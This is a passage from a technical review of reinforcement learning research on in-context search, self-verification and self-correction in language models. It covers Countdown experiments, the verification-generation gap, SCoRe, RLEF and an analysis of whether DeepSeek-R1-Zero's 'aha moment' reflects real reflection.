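The researchers then trained the search model further in two ways. Repeatedly imitating its own correct searches raised accuracy to 55.6%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, short searches raised it to 56.5% and cut the average number of arithmetic mistakes per search from 2.2 to 0.7. Gandhi and colleagues also tested the improved models on 10,000 training problems that the search programs had failed to solve when producing the data. The models solved about 36% of them. But only one of the twelve programs had tried each problem, so another might have solved it.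 Xiang and colleagues report that the models solved about 1% before this further training, and up to 4% after it, of a harder set of 10,000 problems that none of the twelve programs could solve.

The result is real but modest, because every problem in the data has a solution that a program trying all 1,152 paths would find. The models outdid only programs that skip branches. Xiang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the search more efficient but did not produce new search algorithms.

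### When checking is easier than solving

In *e3*, short for "exploration enables extrapolation", Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked what makes reinforcement learning produce useful search. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) defines extrapolation as becoming more accurate when allowed more tokens than in training. This is the third working test for learning within a task, applied to the token budget. The open reasoning models that Setlur and colleagues checked mostly failed it, gaining almost nothing on AIME 2025 when their limit rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

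The explanation starts from the verification-generation gap, the difference in difficulty between checking an answer and finding it. The gap is wide in Countdown, where finding an expression takes a search and checking it takes three operations. It is narrow in multiplication, because the obvious way to check 17 × 24 is to multiply again.

A simple calculation shows why the gap matters. Suppose a model makes up to $k$ attempts at a problem, each attempt fails with probability $p$ independently of the others, and the model always recognizes a correct answer and stops there. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $p^k$. If $p = 0.8$, the model succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt and $1 - 0.8^{10} = 89.3\%$ of the time with up to ten. Training can raise the success rate by improving the guesses, which lowers $p$, or by lengthening the search, which raises $k$.

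Now suppose the checker still accepts every right answer but also accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones. After each attempt the search continues only if the answer was wrong and the checker rejected it, which has probability $s = p(1-f)$. The chance of ending on a right answer is then

$$(1-p)\,\frac{1-s^k}{1-s}.$$

With $f = 0.1$, $s$ is 0.72, and a search of up to ten attempts succeeds 68.8% of the time. In another 27.5% of cases, the model accepts a wrong answer and stops.

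| Attempts allowed | Perfect checker | Accepts 10% of wrong answers | Accepts 25% of wrong answers | Accepts every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 45% | 39% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 50% | 20% |
| No limit | 100% | 71% | 50% | 20% |

An imperfect checker therefore limits the success rate no matter how long the search runs, and the limit is lower on harder problems. If each attempt fails 99% of the time, a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers limits success to about 9%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programming, with human-written tests as the checker. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts. On the harder tasks that remained, further attempts were more likely to produce wrong programs that passed the tests.

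The formula also assumes that 80% is the failure rate on one particular problem. If a model always solves one fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, its overall failure rate is also 80%, but extra attempts don't help.

$1 - p^k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct. Ten separate samples and a perfect outside checker would do equally well, so the formula is no reason to put the attempts in one chain. But a single chain can stop at its first success, here after 4.5 attempts on average, and doesn't need an outside checker. Its attempts can also build on one another, which the formula leaves out.

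### Countdown and multiplication compared

Setlur and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on both tasks. On Countdown, accuracy and response length rose together as the training budget grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Models trained on the smaller budgets kept improving when allowed to write 8 to 16 times as much. On multiplication, accuracy stopped rising once the training budget reached 2,048 tokens, and responses did not grow to use the full budget. Allowing 16 times as many tokens at test time raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

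The researchers then widened the gap by fine-tuning the model, before reinforcement learning, on correct multiplications by a stronger reasoning model that repeatedly checked its intermediate products. Reinforcement learning now lengthened the responses, and the extra tokens improved accuracy. This supports their explanation, although the stronger model's text also showed better ways to multiply and a more expansive style of working, which the model may have learned too.

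*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a larger model, with 36 billion weights. Before training the model to write competition programs, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train it to judge whether a given program was correct. At first the model recognized about 96% of correct programs, but only 78% of the programs it approved were correct. Training raised the second figure to 89%, so it mainly reduced false acceptances, the mistake that creates the ceiling in the table. When the model then learned to write programs, its accuracy reached about 38%, while a model without this preparation leveled off at about 33% with responses of similar length. The prepared model kept improving when the researchers raised its token limit. It also had more training in total, which could account for part of the difference.

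### Why penalizing wrong answers lengthens the search

A gap makes longer search worthwhile, but the model still has to learn to search longer during training. Setlur and colleagues attribute the longer search largely to the negative gradient, the part of the update that makes wrong responses less likely.

Suppose a model playing the example game writes (8 − 6) × 4 + 1 = 9 and stops. After the 9, it had, say, a 90% chance of stopping and a 10% chance of continuing with "Wait". The answer is wrong, so GRPO lowers the probability of every token in the response, including the marker that ends it. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, lowering the probability of stopping raises the probability of the alternatives, including "Wait". The model will now try again more often after an answer like this. If those longer responses succeed more often, the reward for correct answers reinforces them.

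Reinforcement training favors stopping after right answers and continuing after wrong ones, which the model can only do if it can tell them apart. Without a verification-generation gap, meaning that the model is better at checking answers than at producing them, the extra length achieves little. Training the model to imitate correct responses doesn't penalize wrong ones, so it doesn't discourage stopping too early.

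Setlur and colleagues first demonstrated the mechanism in a toy problem with 100 possible guesses and a "stop" action that the untrained policy was very likely to choose. With ordinary GRPO, the average number of guesses rose from 15 to 45 as stopping became rarer. Once the policy had found the right guess often enough, training made that guess very likely and the number of guesses fell again. Without the negative gradient, neither the number of guesses nor the reward increased. Setlur and colleagues proved that when the most likely guess is wrong, penalizing it usually makes the policy's choices more varied.

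In language models, removing the negative gradient had similar effects. On Countdown, the number of attempts per response leveled off, the model tried fewer distinct equations over the course of training, and accuracy was lower. The full method also gained more from a doubled test budget on mathematics problems that QwQ-32B had failed in all 32 attempts. On multiplication, where the gap was small, the negative gradient helped far less. The toy problem's second phase, in which responses become short again, did not appear, presumably because language models rarely find such a shortcut to the answer.

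### Matching difficulty to the token budget

The same mechanism can also shorten the search. A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer scores 0, but it contains no end marker, so the penalty applies only to the text that continued the search. Penalties therefore lengthen the search if most failures stop early and shorten it if most failures reach the limit.

Setlur and colleagues saw this when they trained models on easy mathematics problems with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The model trained at 4,000 was the best of the three when tested at 4,000, but it did not improve when its test budget rose from 8,000 to 32,000. Training at 16,000 was less stable, and the resulting model did worse when tested at 16,000 than the one trained at 8,000. With a training budget of 8,000, easy problems alone also gave better results on AIME 2025 at 32,000 tokens than mixtures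 that included harder ones. AIME problems are themselves hard, but training on hard problems had taught the model to answer too soon.

Their solution is a curriculum that raises difficulty and budget together. For each set of problems $D$, they choose the smallest budget $B$, above a reasonable minimum, for which

$$J(\pi; D, 2B) \le \kappa \, J(\pi; D, B),$$

where $J$ is the current model's performance at the given budget and $\kappa$ is set to 1.2. In words, they increase the budget until doubling it would improve performance by no more than a fifth. For mathematics, the rule led to 8,000 tokens for the easy problems, followed by 16,000 for the medium and hard ones. A budget of 24,000 would also have been reasonable for the second stage, but they did not have enough GPU memory.

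Starting from Qwen3-1.7B, the full recipe raised pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 35.5% to 43.8% and pass@32 from 65.2% to 67.2%. On HMMT 2025, another competition, pass@1 rose from 22.2% to 24.7%. The model had trained with at most 16,000 tokens but was still improving at 32,000, and it used the extra tokens better than when the researchers forced it to continue by inserting "Wait". The AIME pass@1 gain is substantial for a model of this size. The pass@32 gain is little more than half a problem out of 30, so it is weak evidence in the debate about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

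Later work confirms the warning about short budgets. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of 4,000 tokens, although the untrained model never finished an AIME problem within that limit. Training raised accuracy by 34.8 points at 4,000 tokens and lowered it by 30.2 points at 64,000. At the 64,000-token limit, the trained model wrote about 5,000 tokens on average and the original model about 27,000. Making the trained model continue after its answer did not restore the lost accuracy.

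Zavidnyi and colleagues also compared two runs with a limit of 8,000 tokens, one trained on GSM8K's easy word problems and the other on competition mathematics. The GSM8K run lost only 6.8 points at 64,000 tokens, compared with 22.3 for the other run. This agrees with the decision in *e3* to begin with easy problems, but the GSM8K run also gained less at 8,000 tokens, 11.6 points instead of 41.3. The negative gradient can't be the whole explanation for the damage, because training the model to imitate reasoning that the researchers had artificially cut short caused it too. None of the changes they tried kept both the full gain at the training budget and the original model's accuracy at long budgets.

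### Sequential search against parallel sampling

These results show that a model can learn to use a longer chain well, but not whether the same computation would do more good spread over separate attempts. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared the two approaches using the same amount of computation, which the Stream of Search experiment had not done. They trained small models from scratch on Countdown and on hard Sudoku puzzles. One model learned from written-out depth-first searches, which follow a branch to its end before turning back. The other learned only from correct solutions and could sample many answers, getting credit if any of them was correct. Parallel sampling did better on Countdown, while sequential search did better on Sudoku.

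The amount of computation is part of the reason. A language model compares each token it writes with all earlier tokens, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. One response of 4,096 tokens requires about 8.4 million comparisons, while eight responses of 512 tokens require about 1.05 million in total.

A model that learns by imitating written searches also learns their flaws. In one search that Gandhi and colleagues print, the target is 18 and the program writes down the pair 30 and 12 early on, but it lists 24 other pairs before subtracting 12 from 30. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the search model made many mistakes on the same Countdown problems where the depth-first program had, while the direct model solved most problems within ten attempts. Making the search model larger didn't help on Countdown, but leaving one step out of the written searches raised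 the number of test problems solved from 102 to 124 out of 200, apparently because the model could do that step without writing it down.

These faults don't explain why Sudoku came out differently. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to the depth of the search. A Countdown solution with four numbers takes three moves, so starting again loses little work, but a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells, and starting again discards the correct entries along with the mistake. When they chained two Countdown problems together to make a deeper one, the advantage of parallel sampling shrank and sometimes reversed. Making Sudoku shallower narrowed the gap for the larger model, but the results for the smaller one were less clear.

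After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the Countdown search model solved nearly 70% of the problems at 4,096 tokens, compared with 57% for the program it had learned from, and its mistakes no longer followed that program's pattern. This is better evidence of a learned search strategy than Stream of Search provided. Still, the model only reached about the level that parallel sampling had reached before any reinforcement learning. GRPO also greatly improved the direct model's first answer, but made the model's samples so similar that drawing more of them helped little.

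Parallel sampling relies heavily on a good checker, and in this comparison it had a perfect one. When Qin and colleagues replaced the checker with majority voting, drawing many samples worked about as well as drawing one, partly because a Countdown problem can have several correct solutions that split the vote. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found a related weakness in mathematics. For many problems, correct answers appeared among 10,000 samples but too rarely to win a vote. In-context search is most useful in such cases, provided the model can check its own work well enough.

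In newer comparisons, neither method has been better in general. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one long reasoning attempt with eight attempts without reasoning on three sets of programming problems, using public tests to choose among answers. On one set, the eight attempts were almost as accurate as the long one and used less than half the time and energy. On another, the long attempt was faster and 1.3 points more accurate. On the third, the eight attempts were 1.3 points more accurate and used similar amounts of time and energy.

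*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of using further computation with recent reasoning models, which already search within each answer. On 60 hard mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 76.7% with one answer. Having the model criticize and revise that answer raised accuracy to 80.0% and cost 9.6 cents per problem. Drawing two answers and taking a vote cost 9.8 cents and gave 78.3%, which is one fewer problem solved. Drawing three answers and having the same model choose among them gave 86.7% but cost almost twice as much. In programming, Qwen3-Next gained nothing from revision, but drawing a second sample and selecting with public tests raised its score by 6 points.

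Their accounting of revision shows why strong models have less to gain from it. If a share $a$ of first answers is correct, and revision repairs a share $r$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $d$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,d.$$

A model that corrects 30% of its wrong answers and makes 5% of its right ones wrong improves its accuracy only if fewer than 86% of its first answers are correct.

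In competitive programming, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance combined parallel and sequential search. Their system ran 16 separate attempts, each with up to 16 rounds of checking and refining a solution, and submitted the solution that scored highest in the model's own checks. That solution was correct about as often as the underlying model got at least one correct answer in 16 independent tries, and the system used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. An outside program started each round and ranked the finished solutions, so only part of this search took place inside a chain of thought. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* gives the model more control by training it on Countdown to decide when to continue a single line of search and when to split the work among parallel threads.

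## Training a model to correct its own mistakes

A model guesses, checks and revises within a single long chain of thought, so it is hard to tell which of these skills training has improved. Much of the research on self-correction uses a simpler setting with two episodes, in which the model answers, then reads its answer and answers again.

Self-correction means replacing a wrong result with a right one when nothing outside the model has signaled the mistake. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this intrinsic self-correction and distinguish it from correction that relies on outside feedback, such as a failed test or a grader's verdict. Asking the model to look again reveals a mistake if the request follows only wrong answers, but not if it follows every answer. Restating an answer in better words or with more confidence isn't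 self-correction.

### Four possible outcomes

Each attempt can be right or wrong, which gives four possible transitions. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems on its first attempt and then revises either cautiously or eagerly:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Cautious revision | Eager revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 57 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 12 |
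| Wrong | Wrong | 32 | 28 |
| **Right after revision** | | **65** | **57** |

A model that revises more readily corrects more mistakes, but its accuracy still falls because it changes 15 right answers to wrong ones and corrects only 12 wrong ones. A model that always repeats its first answer neither gains nor loses accuracy, so repetition is the safe choice for a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

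### Asking a model to check itself

Huang and colleagues had several models answer questions, review their answers and answer again. After two rounds of review, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5, from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4, and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama 2. Other wordings of the review prompt didn't help. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

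Earlier studies had reported gains from the same kind of prompting, but they had used the answer key to stop the process once the model was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8% without the key and rose to 89.7% with it. If a model keeps choosing until the key stops it, it can find the right option by elimination, even if its reviews are worthless.

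Some other gains came from a weak first prompt. In one writing task, self-correction had raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

### Why imitating corrections falls short

If prompting doesn't work, an obvious next step is to train the model on examples of corrections. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recursive Introspection* that these examples should contain the learner's own mistakes. In their method, RISE, the learner makes several attempts at a problem, and a stronger model then supplies a better answer. The learner trains on these sequences, with more weight on the better answers, and the process repeats with the updated model. After two rounds, Llama 2 7B scored 37.3% on GSM8K with one attempt and 55.0% with five successive attempts.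 A majority vote over five independent first attempts scored 51.0%.

The five-attempt score is itself a majority vote over the successive answers. The paper's example retry prompt labels the model's answer incorrect, whether or not it is, so the model doesn't have to identify which answers need correcting. RISE also depended heavily on the stronger model. When Llama 3 8B was trained on the best of its own samples instead, its score rose from 65.6% to 73.8% over five attempts, while a vote over five independent samples reached 80.7%. Before this training, five attempts already raised its score by 7.2 points, only one point less than afterwards.

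Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, examined what goes wrong when a model learns only from its own data. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics and tested it on 500 held-out problems. One supervised method, STaR, trains the model to imitate its own revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another, Pair-SFT, pairs a wrong answer with a right answer that the model gave separately. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The last row shows their method, SCoRe. Figures are percentages of all problems.

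| Training | First attempt right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Second attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 41.4 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 19.6 | 5.4 | 41.2 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 54.0 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 54.2 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 64.4 |

Every training example in plain STaR replaces a wrong answer, so none shows a right answer being kept, and the model continued changing right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples in which both attempts are right largely stopped this, but the model also corrected fewer mistakes. With Pair-SFT, the same addition produced a model whose second attempt was never better or worse than its first, which Kumar and colleagues call behavior collapse.

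Pair-SFT has a second problem, called distribution shift. During training, the model got steadily better at repairing a fixed set of answers from the original model, even on problems outside the training set. But it got worse at repairing its own answers, because training had changed the mistakes it made. The same thing happened in programming. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, its accuracy fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second.

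### Why rewarding the right answer is not enough

Reinforcement learning avoids the distribution shift because the model practices on the mistakes it currently makes, but it does not prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

This happens because, as in the clothing game, a model that can learn to answer the training problems on the first attempt gains nothing by learning to correct itself. RL² adds up the reward from both attempts, so a model that answers correctly and repeats its answer gets 2, while one that answers wrongly and then corrects itself gets 1. E-RL² rewards only the last attempt, so both models get 1.

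SCoRe trains the model in two stages to avoid this problem. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and strongly penalizes any change in how the model writes the first attempt. First attempts so keep their usual mistakes, and the model can increase its reward mainly by revising better.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

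$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

with $\alpha = 10$. Repairing a wrong answer earns 11, keeping a right one earns 1, staying wrong earns 0 and spoiling a right answer costs 10.

SCoRe credits each attempt only with its own reward, so the first attempt gains nothing from a deliberate mistake, even though repairing that mistake earns the second attempt 11. The drawback is that the first attempt also gains nothing from being informative, so SCoRe does not train exploration as meta-RL is meant to.

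With $\alpha = 10$, the bonus makes the second attempt's reward equal to $11r_2 - 10r_1$. Once the first attempt is written, $r_1$ is the same for every possible second attempt, so in a plain policy-gradient update its effect on the second attempt averages out to zero over many samples. On average, then, the bonus works like multiplying the second attempt's reward by eleven, which gives it more weight against the first attempt's reward and the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

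### What SCoRe achieved

In mathematics, SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone when revising. The untrained model's accuracy fell 11.2 points between its first and second attempts, while the SCoRe model's rose 4.4. The difference is the paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points, of which 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. Corrections rose from 23 to 29 out of 500 problems. Because the SCoRe model also made fewer mistakes on its first attempt, the share it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

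With SCoRe, the model learned more about fixing wrong answers in programming. On HumanEval, the share of problems it got wrong on the first attempt and right on the second rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. After SCoRe training, its accuracy was 52.4% on the first attempt and 64.6% on the second.

Both stages helped in mathematics. The gain from the first attempt to the second was 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Removing either one lowered the gain by only about ten problems out of 500, so these comparisons are suggestive at best. Kumar and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. It scored 61.8% on its first attempt and 59.4% after revising. SCoRe's second attempt was only 2.6 points better than this model's first, and it took roughly twice the computation.

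SCoRe looks better when it can generate more solutions per problem. With 32 solutions and majority voting, sampling every solution independently raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points. Further revisions helped slightly and then stopped helping, perhaps because the model had trained with only one round of revision. SCoRe therefore weakly passes the first working test for learning within a task, which is that accuracy should rise with more episodes.

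### When tests supply the feedback

Running a program can show the model that wrote it that it made a mistake. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 models up to three tries at each competitive programming problem. After a failed try, the model saw which public tests had failed and how. The reward was 1 if the final program passed both the public and hidden tests, and −1 if it didn't. An invalid program before the final one incurred a penalty of 0.2.

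This training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on the test set from 27.5% to 40.1%. Supervised training on more than 313,000 successful attempts left it at 27.2%. Before reinforcement learning, the model did only slightly better with three tries and feedback (27.4%) than with three independent tries (26.2%). Afterwards it scored 40.1% with feedback and 30.3% with independent tries, so much of the improvement came from learning to use the earlier tries.

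When the trained model received feedback from an unrelated problem, it improved less over successive tries, but the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly. Gehring and colleagues conclude that the model was still trying varied programs but could no longer make targeted repairs. The model could still infer from a request for another try that its last program had failed, because the exchange ended as soon as a program passed the real public tests.

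They also trained the 8-billion-weight model without feedback between attempts. Its score rose only from 10.5% to 10.9%, while the version with feedback reached 16.0%. Rewarding a sequence of attempts helped this model little without feedback on the earlier ones.

### Mistakes in the model's own text

Failure to correct a mistake can have two causes. The model may be unable to recognize the mistake, or it may be able to recognize it but carry on regardless. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates them by inserting the same mistake either into the user's message or into the model's own response. The self-correction blind spot is then

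$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the mistake is in the model's text}}{\text{accuracy when it is in the user's text}}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of mistakes in the user's text but only 28% of the same mistakes in its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. The mistakes ranged from an incorrect sum for 1 + 1 to faulty steps in competition mathematics. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better with mistakes in their own text.

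Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. At least half of the examples in the ordinary fine-tuning collections contained no word such as "Wait" or "However", while typical examples written by reasoning models contained dozens of them. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Without any training, adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89% on average across the models.

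This success with fine-tuning does not necessarily contradict Kumar and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. Tsui inserted mistakes that the model had not made. Pair-SFT also made a model better at correcting other models' mistakes, but it failed on the model's own. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The mistakes they missed may have been beyond their ability, so 64.5% is a poor guide to how often a model overlooks a mistake it could have fixed.

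The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model change a right answer to a wrong one, which was the problem with the 2023 prompts.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found less of a blind spot in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They inserted errors into models' chains of thought, and the models corrected them robustly, even without training for long reasoning. The position of the error may partly explain the difference. In Tsui's simplest example, the inserted mistake is a complete answer, so the model can stop there, whereas a model in the middle of its reasoning has to keep writing. Both papers suggest that models have some ability to correct mistakes before reasoning training brings it out.

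Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The same mistake produced different internal activity depending on whether it appeared in the user's text or the model's own. Shifting the activity toward the pattern for user text made the models correct more of their own mistakes. Adding "Wait" caused almost none of this shift, so "Wait" seems to work in some other way.

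### Training the checking itself

SCoRe rewards a successful revision but doesn't separately reward recognizing a mistake. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards that recognition directly. The model answers mathematics problems, and a program marks the answers. The model is then given each problem with one of its answers and earns a reward only for correctly judging whether that answer is right. The answers come from the current model, which avoids the distribution shift. Each training batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so always approving or always rejecting would be correct only half the time.

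Although this training never rewarded a correct solution, it improved the models' solutions about as much as ordinary training did. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Model size (billions of weights) | Accuracy, trained to answer | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to answer | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
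| 3 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Chen and colleagues say the responses are shorter because the model checks its work when something is probably wrong and skips needless rechecking. To test this, they had models continue 1,545 partial solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. The model trained to judge recovered much more often than the one trained to answer, which was barely better than the untrained model. As in Tsui's benchmark, though, the mistakes were not the model's own. The gains in accuracy may also come partly from practice at solving problems, because judging an answer means solving the problem again when the verification-generation gap is narrow.

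They also report that learning to answer does not teach a model to judge. When the models judged another model's solutions, this held for the two smaller ones but not for the largest. The 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy as a judge stayed at about 46% after answer training and rose to 62% after judgment training. At 7 billion weights, answer training raised accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as high as the 69.5% from judgment training. The asymmetry may therefore shrink in larger models, but the study tested none above 7 billion weights.

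Judgment training alone was also weaker than answer training on some hard problems. On AIME 2025, the largest model scored 11.7% after judgment training, with responses averaging about 1,400 tokens, and 18.1% after answer training, with responses averaging about 6,400. Alternating the two kinds of training gave a score of 17.7% and the best average over the six benchmarks, 40.3%.

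## Where self-verification comes from

DeepSeek-R1-Zero received no separate reward for revising an answer or recognizing a mistake, yet its developers reported that it came to check its own work. If they are right, the outer loop of reinforcement training produced an inner loop of self-correction that nobody had designed. That would count against Xiang and colleagues' view that meta-RL does not arise from standard reinforcement learning.

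### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which means it had been pretrained on large amounts of text but not trained further. It skipped supervised fine-tuning and rewarded only correctness and format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and that majority voting raised the final figure to 86.7%. Responses also became much longer.

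The evidence for reflection comes from word counts and one example. Three people chose ten words that suggest reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The model's use of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

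The example is a response to an algebra problem, written by an intermediate version of the model. After squaring an equation twice, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the original equation. The developers describe this as an aha moment for them too. But the second attempt opens with the same squaring step as the first, and the printed excerpt stops before any answer, so it shows the model starting again but not correcting a mistake.

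Another problem with the account of a sudden change is that a higher length limit may explain much of the surge in "wait." The developers doubled the limit at step 8,200, and they attribute the jump in accuracy and length at that step to this change. "Wait" became frequent at almost the same time. Doubling the limit would have kept some long searches from being penalized for running out of room and given the model more room to reconsider. It can't explain the occasional uses of "wait" before step 7,000. Measuring how much the higher limit contributed to the later surge would take a second run with a constant limit.

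The gradual rise in the ten words is also less impressive because responses got longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, to both DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Average length was about eight times greater for R1-Zero, rising from 621 to 4,965 characters for correct responses and from 1,039 to 8,206 for incorrect ones. If DeepSeek counted words per response, the ten words grew no faster than the text around them, and any long argument contains "but" and "however".

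GRPO can make responses longer by dividing each response's advantage by its length, so greater length alone is not evidence of reflection. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives −0.00058 per token at 1,000 tokens, but only −0.000058 at 10,000. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong responses stopped growing steadily longer.

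### Words, behavior and benefit

The claim that self-verification "emerged" can mean that certain words appeared, that the model began to check its work, or that checking improved its answers. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

In one Countdown experiment, a model began by writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it still checked each combination, but without comment, until it found the right one. A model can also use the language of checking without checking its work. Liu and colleagues give the example of a response that proposes to increase a number $k$ "and check again", which only describes going through the possible values in order.

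### Tracing "wait"

Kou, Hou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models in *Inherited, Not Invented* (October 2026). They collected answers from 120 models and training checkpoints to 500 MATH problems and counted how often the word appeared per 1,000 tokens. They treated rates below 0.05 as near absence. Some of their results are below, with accuracy on the same problems.

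| Model | Training | Accuracy before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement on a base model | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | Reinforcement on a base model | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner 4B | Reinforcement on a base model | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of reasoning text | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
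| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Reinforcement on a base model | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement runs that started from base models that almost never used the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. The exception was General-Reasoner 4B, and they suspect that its base model had already been trained on reasoning text. Of 14 models that learned by imitating reasoning text, 13 began using the word. OLMo-3 began using it during mid-training, a later stage of pretraining on selected data, which in this case included written-out reasoning.

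Reinforcement training can make a word like "wait" much more common if the base model already uses it. This happened in OLMo-3, but it depends on the training recipe. Another version of GRPO, starting from the same base model, made the word slightly less common. Some of the increase in OLMo-3 may come from the model getting stuck in loops rather than from reflection. When the researchers sampled with less randomness, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit.

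Kou and colleagues also planted the word "Wait" in a small Qwen model by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with that word. The model then wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement training, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens. It also vanished when the researchers raised the length limit, so pressure to be brief was not the cause. The planted word probably had little to do with mistakes, and nothing in the reward favored keeping it.

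The largest model in these reinforcement runs had 32 billion weights, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model, and it wrote "wait" before any reinforcement. The word's appearance in DeepSeek-R1-Zero is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement produced anything new.

### Reflection before reinforcement

The behavior also seems to appear before reinforcement training. Liu and colleagues detected it by combining a list of phrases such as "double-check" with the judgment of a second language model. Nearly all the base models they tested produced some reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. In one response, DeepSeek-V3-Base stops partway through a problem about Pascal's triangle, writes that it is overthinking and tries again. The test is lenient because a question counts if any one of eight responses contains reflection. Another of the printed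 examples, which begins "Aha! I can use this", contains a new idea rather than a check.

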